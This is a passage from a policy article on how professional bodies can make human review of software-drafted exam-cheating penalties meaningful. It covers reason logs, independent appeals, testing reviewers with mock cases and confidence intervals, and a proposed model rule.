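The record should show which parts of the recording the reviewer watched, what the candidate said, both findings and the reasons for them. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its employees had contributed. The ICO, in its audit guidance, asks for a log of overrides with reasons. The body should also require equally full reasons when a reviewer agrees with the software, so that accepting the draft is not the easier choice.

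Reviewers are probably not considering each case if the same sentence appears in dozens of files, or if the system shows that nobody opened the recording. A high rate of agreement with the tool is weaker evidence of this, as the EDPS acknowledges. For example, an external audit found that Spanish police using the domestic violence tool VioGén agreed with it in 95% of cases.

The Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm. An organisation should tell its reviewers what it measures. After a mistake, the organisation should check whether the software, workload or instructions were the cause before blaming the reviewer who signed the decision.

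Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the first decision, because the first reviewer has already committed to a view in writing and procedural fairness requires an unbiased decision-maker. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also draft guidance, asks for a suitably qualified reviewer who can see the original facts and considers any new evidence, but it does not expressly require a different person. The appeal officer should read the candidate's evidence before the first reviewer's finding, because a colleague's opinion can also anchor their judgement.

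The ICO regards frequent reversals as a possible sign of a problem with the system, but they can also reveal a problem with one reviewer. If the appeal officer overturned five of the ten penalties that one reviewer had supported, the body should reopen that reviewer's other cases, including those of people who never appealed. A low number of reversals is not reassuring if hardly anyone appeals.

### Test reviewers with known errors

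An organisation can appear to follow all eight steps while its reviewers still miss most of the mistakes. The most direct test is to plant mistakes for reviewers to find. In X-ray security screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them. The EDPS paper recommends it as a model for keeping reviewers alert. The Dutch authority and the ICO suggest a similar technique, which they call "mystery shopping".

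The certification body needs to reverse the airport test by using innocent people flagged by the software. It could ask volunteers to sit mock exams without cheating but glance at a clock or talk to a toddler, then attach a recommended penalty to each recording. The body would know that every recommendation was wrong, and no real candidate would be at risk. Fifty such cases take 37.5 hours to review, so the body should spread them over several exam sessions, which will also make them less conspicuous.

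Suppose the reviewers reject 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations. The catch rate is 40%, but a different 50 cases might have given a somewhat different rate. The Wilson method, a standard formula for such percentages, gives the 95% interval as (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n). With p = 0.40, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from roughly 28% to 54%.

The body can conclude that its reviewers miss a large share of wrong recommendations, probably between 46% and 72%. If they do as badly with real cases, about 59 of the 99 honest candidates will be penalised. The body cannot blame this result on bad luck, because even a 46% miss rate is far higher than any it could defend to a candidate. To be confident that reviewers catch more than 80% of wrong recommendations, it would need to see them catch at least 46 of the 50.

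The test doesn't measure how reviewers treat correct recommendations. Someone who rejected 40% of all drafts at random would also catch about 20 of the 50, so the body should add another 50 mock exams in which volunteers really do cheat. If reviewers wrongly reject 20 of those as well, they are probably guessing. If they reject only two, they can tell correct accusations from false ones but accept too many false ones.

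The body can't rank individual reviewers by these results either. If five people had ten cases each, someone who caught four would have a catch rate with an interval from 17% to 69%. The overall result also depends on how closely the mistakes in the mock exams resemble real ones, and on whether reviewers recognise the exams as tests.

The body can use the provisional findings to see where errors arise and decide what to change. Suppose reviewers reached the right provisional finding in 32 of the 50 cases, but switched to the wrong one in 12 of those after seeing the score. To prevent those 12 errors, the body should stop showing the score to reviewers, or show it only to the appeal officer. In the other 18 cases, the reviewers misjudged the evidence and would need better training, more time or more information from the candidate.

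If an organisation added a second reviewer and each reviewer independently caught 40% of the wrong recommendations, 36% would get past both (0.6 × 0.6) and the pair would catch 64%. The real figure would probably be lower, because both watch the same recording and may misread the same glance.

Until the results improve, the body should stop issuing penalties based on these reviews and reopen earlier cases that reviewers decided under the same conditions. It should then repeat the test with new recordings. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 the next time, the interval would be 56% to 81%, a clear improvement. If they caught 25, the difference could easily be chance.

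Better review cannot make every system fit for use. Under the EDPS checklist, a system is unfit for use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. Even a perfect reviewer at the certification body would have to reject 99 of the 144 drafts, so by that standard the body should stop using the software to draft penalties. It could still use the software's flags to choose which recordings to watch.

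### A model rule for professional bodies

An association could adopt the following rule for membership, credentialing and disciplinary cases. It is stricter than most of the law, and each clause addresses a particular way reviews fail.

> 1. This rule applies whenever software scores, flags, ranks or summarises a person's case, or recommends an outcome.

The clause describes what the software does, so it covers a general chatbot even if nobody thinks of the chatbot as a decision tool. An association that copied the UK's legal test could fail to cover AI summaries, because the ICO regards most meeting summaries as outside that test.

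> 2. Software may approve applications and renewals that meet fixed conditions, and may mark answers against a fixed key. Only the person or committee named in the bylaws may refuse anyone on other grounds, or suspend, expel or penalise anyone. They must decide before the outcome takes effect.

Routine renewals go through without delay. Someone who fails a multiple-choice exam can have the paper marked again, but software cannot reject an applicant on character grounds or decide that a candidate cheated. The clause also covers temporary suspensions.

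> 3. Decision-makers must examine the original evidence and the person's response. They must record a provisional finding before they see any score or recommendation from software.

This prevents a committee from approving a list of names and gives the person a chance to respond before the decision. The provisional finding also lets the association measure how often the software changes people's minds.

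> 4. An AI summary does not replace the documents it summarises. Anyone who uses one must label it, check it against the originals and let the person concerned correct it.

A reader who sees only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out, but the candidate often can. The clause removes much of the time saving, because somebody still has to read the file. A summary is still useful as a guide to a long file.

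> 5. Decision-makers must give written reasons that the person can check. A score, flag or summary is never a sufficient reason.

A statement such as "You read from a sheet at 14:32" meets this clause, unlike "the software detected irregularities". The association has to drop the case if the only evidence is a score.

> 6. Someone who took no part in the decision must hear any appeal. The decision does not take effect until the appeal is decided, unless delay would put other people in danger.

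The exception is for cases such as that of an anaesthetist who may be unsafe to practise, and it would rarely cover suspected cheating in an exam. An association that uses the exception should hear the appeal within days, because the member is already out of work.

> 7. At least once a year, the association must test its reviewers with cases whose correct outcome it knows, and report the results to its members. If reviewers miss the target the board set beforehand, the association must stop using the software in these cases until they meet it.

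The board has to choose the target before the test, because if it saw a result of 40% first, it might decide that was good enough. The duty to stop using the software gives managers who want to keep it a reason to give reviewers enough time. A small association with five disciplinary cases a year could share mock cases with others that rent the same software.
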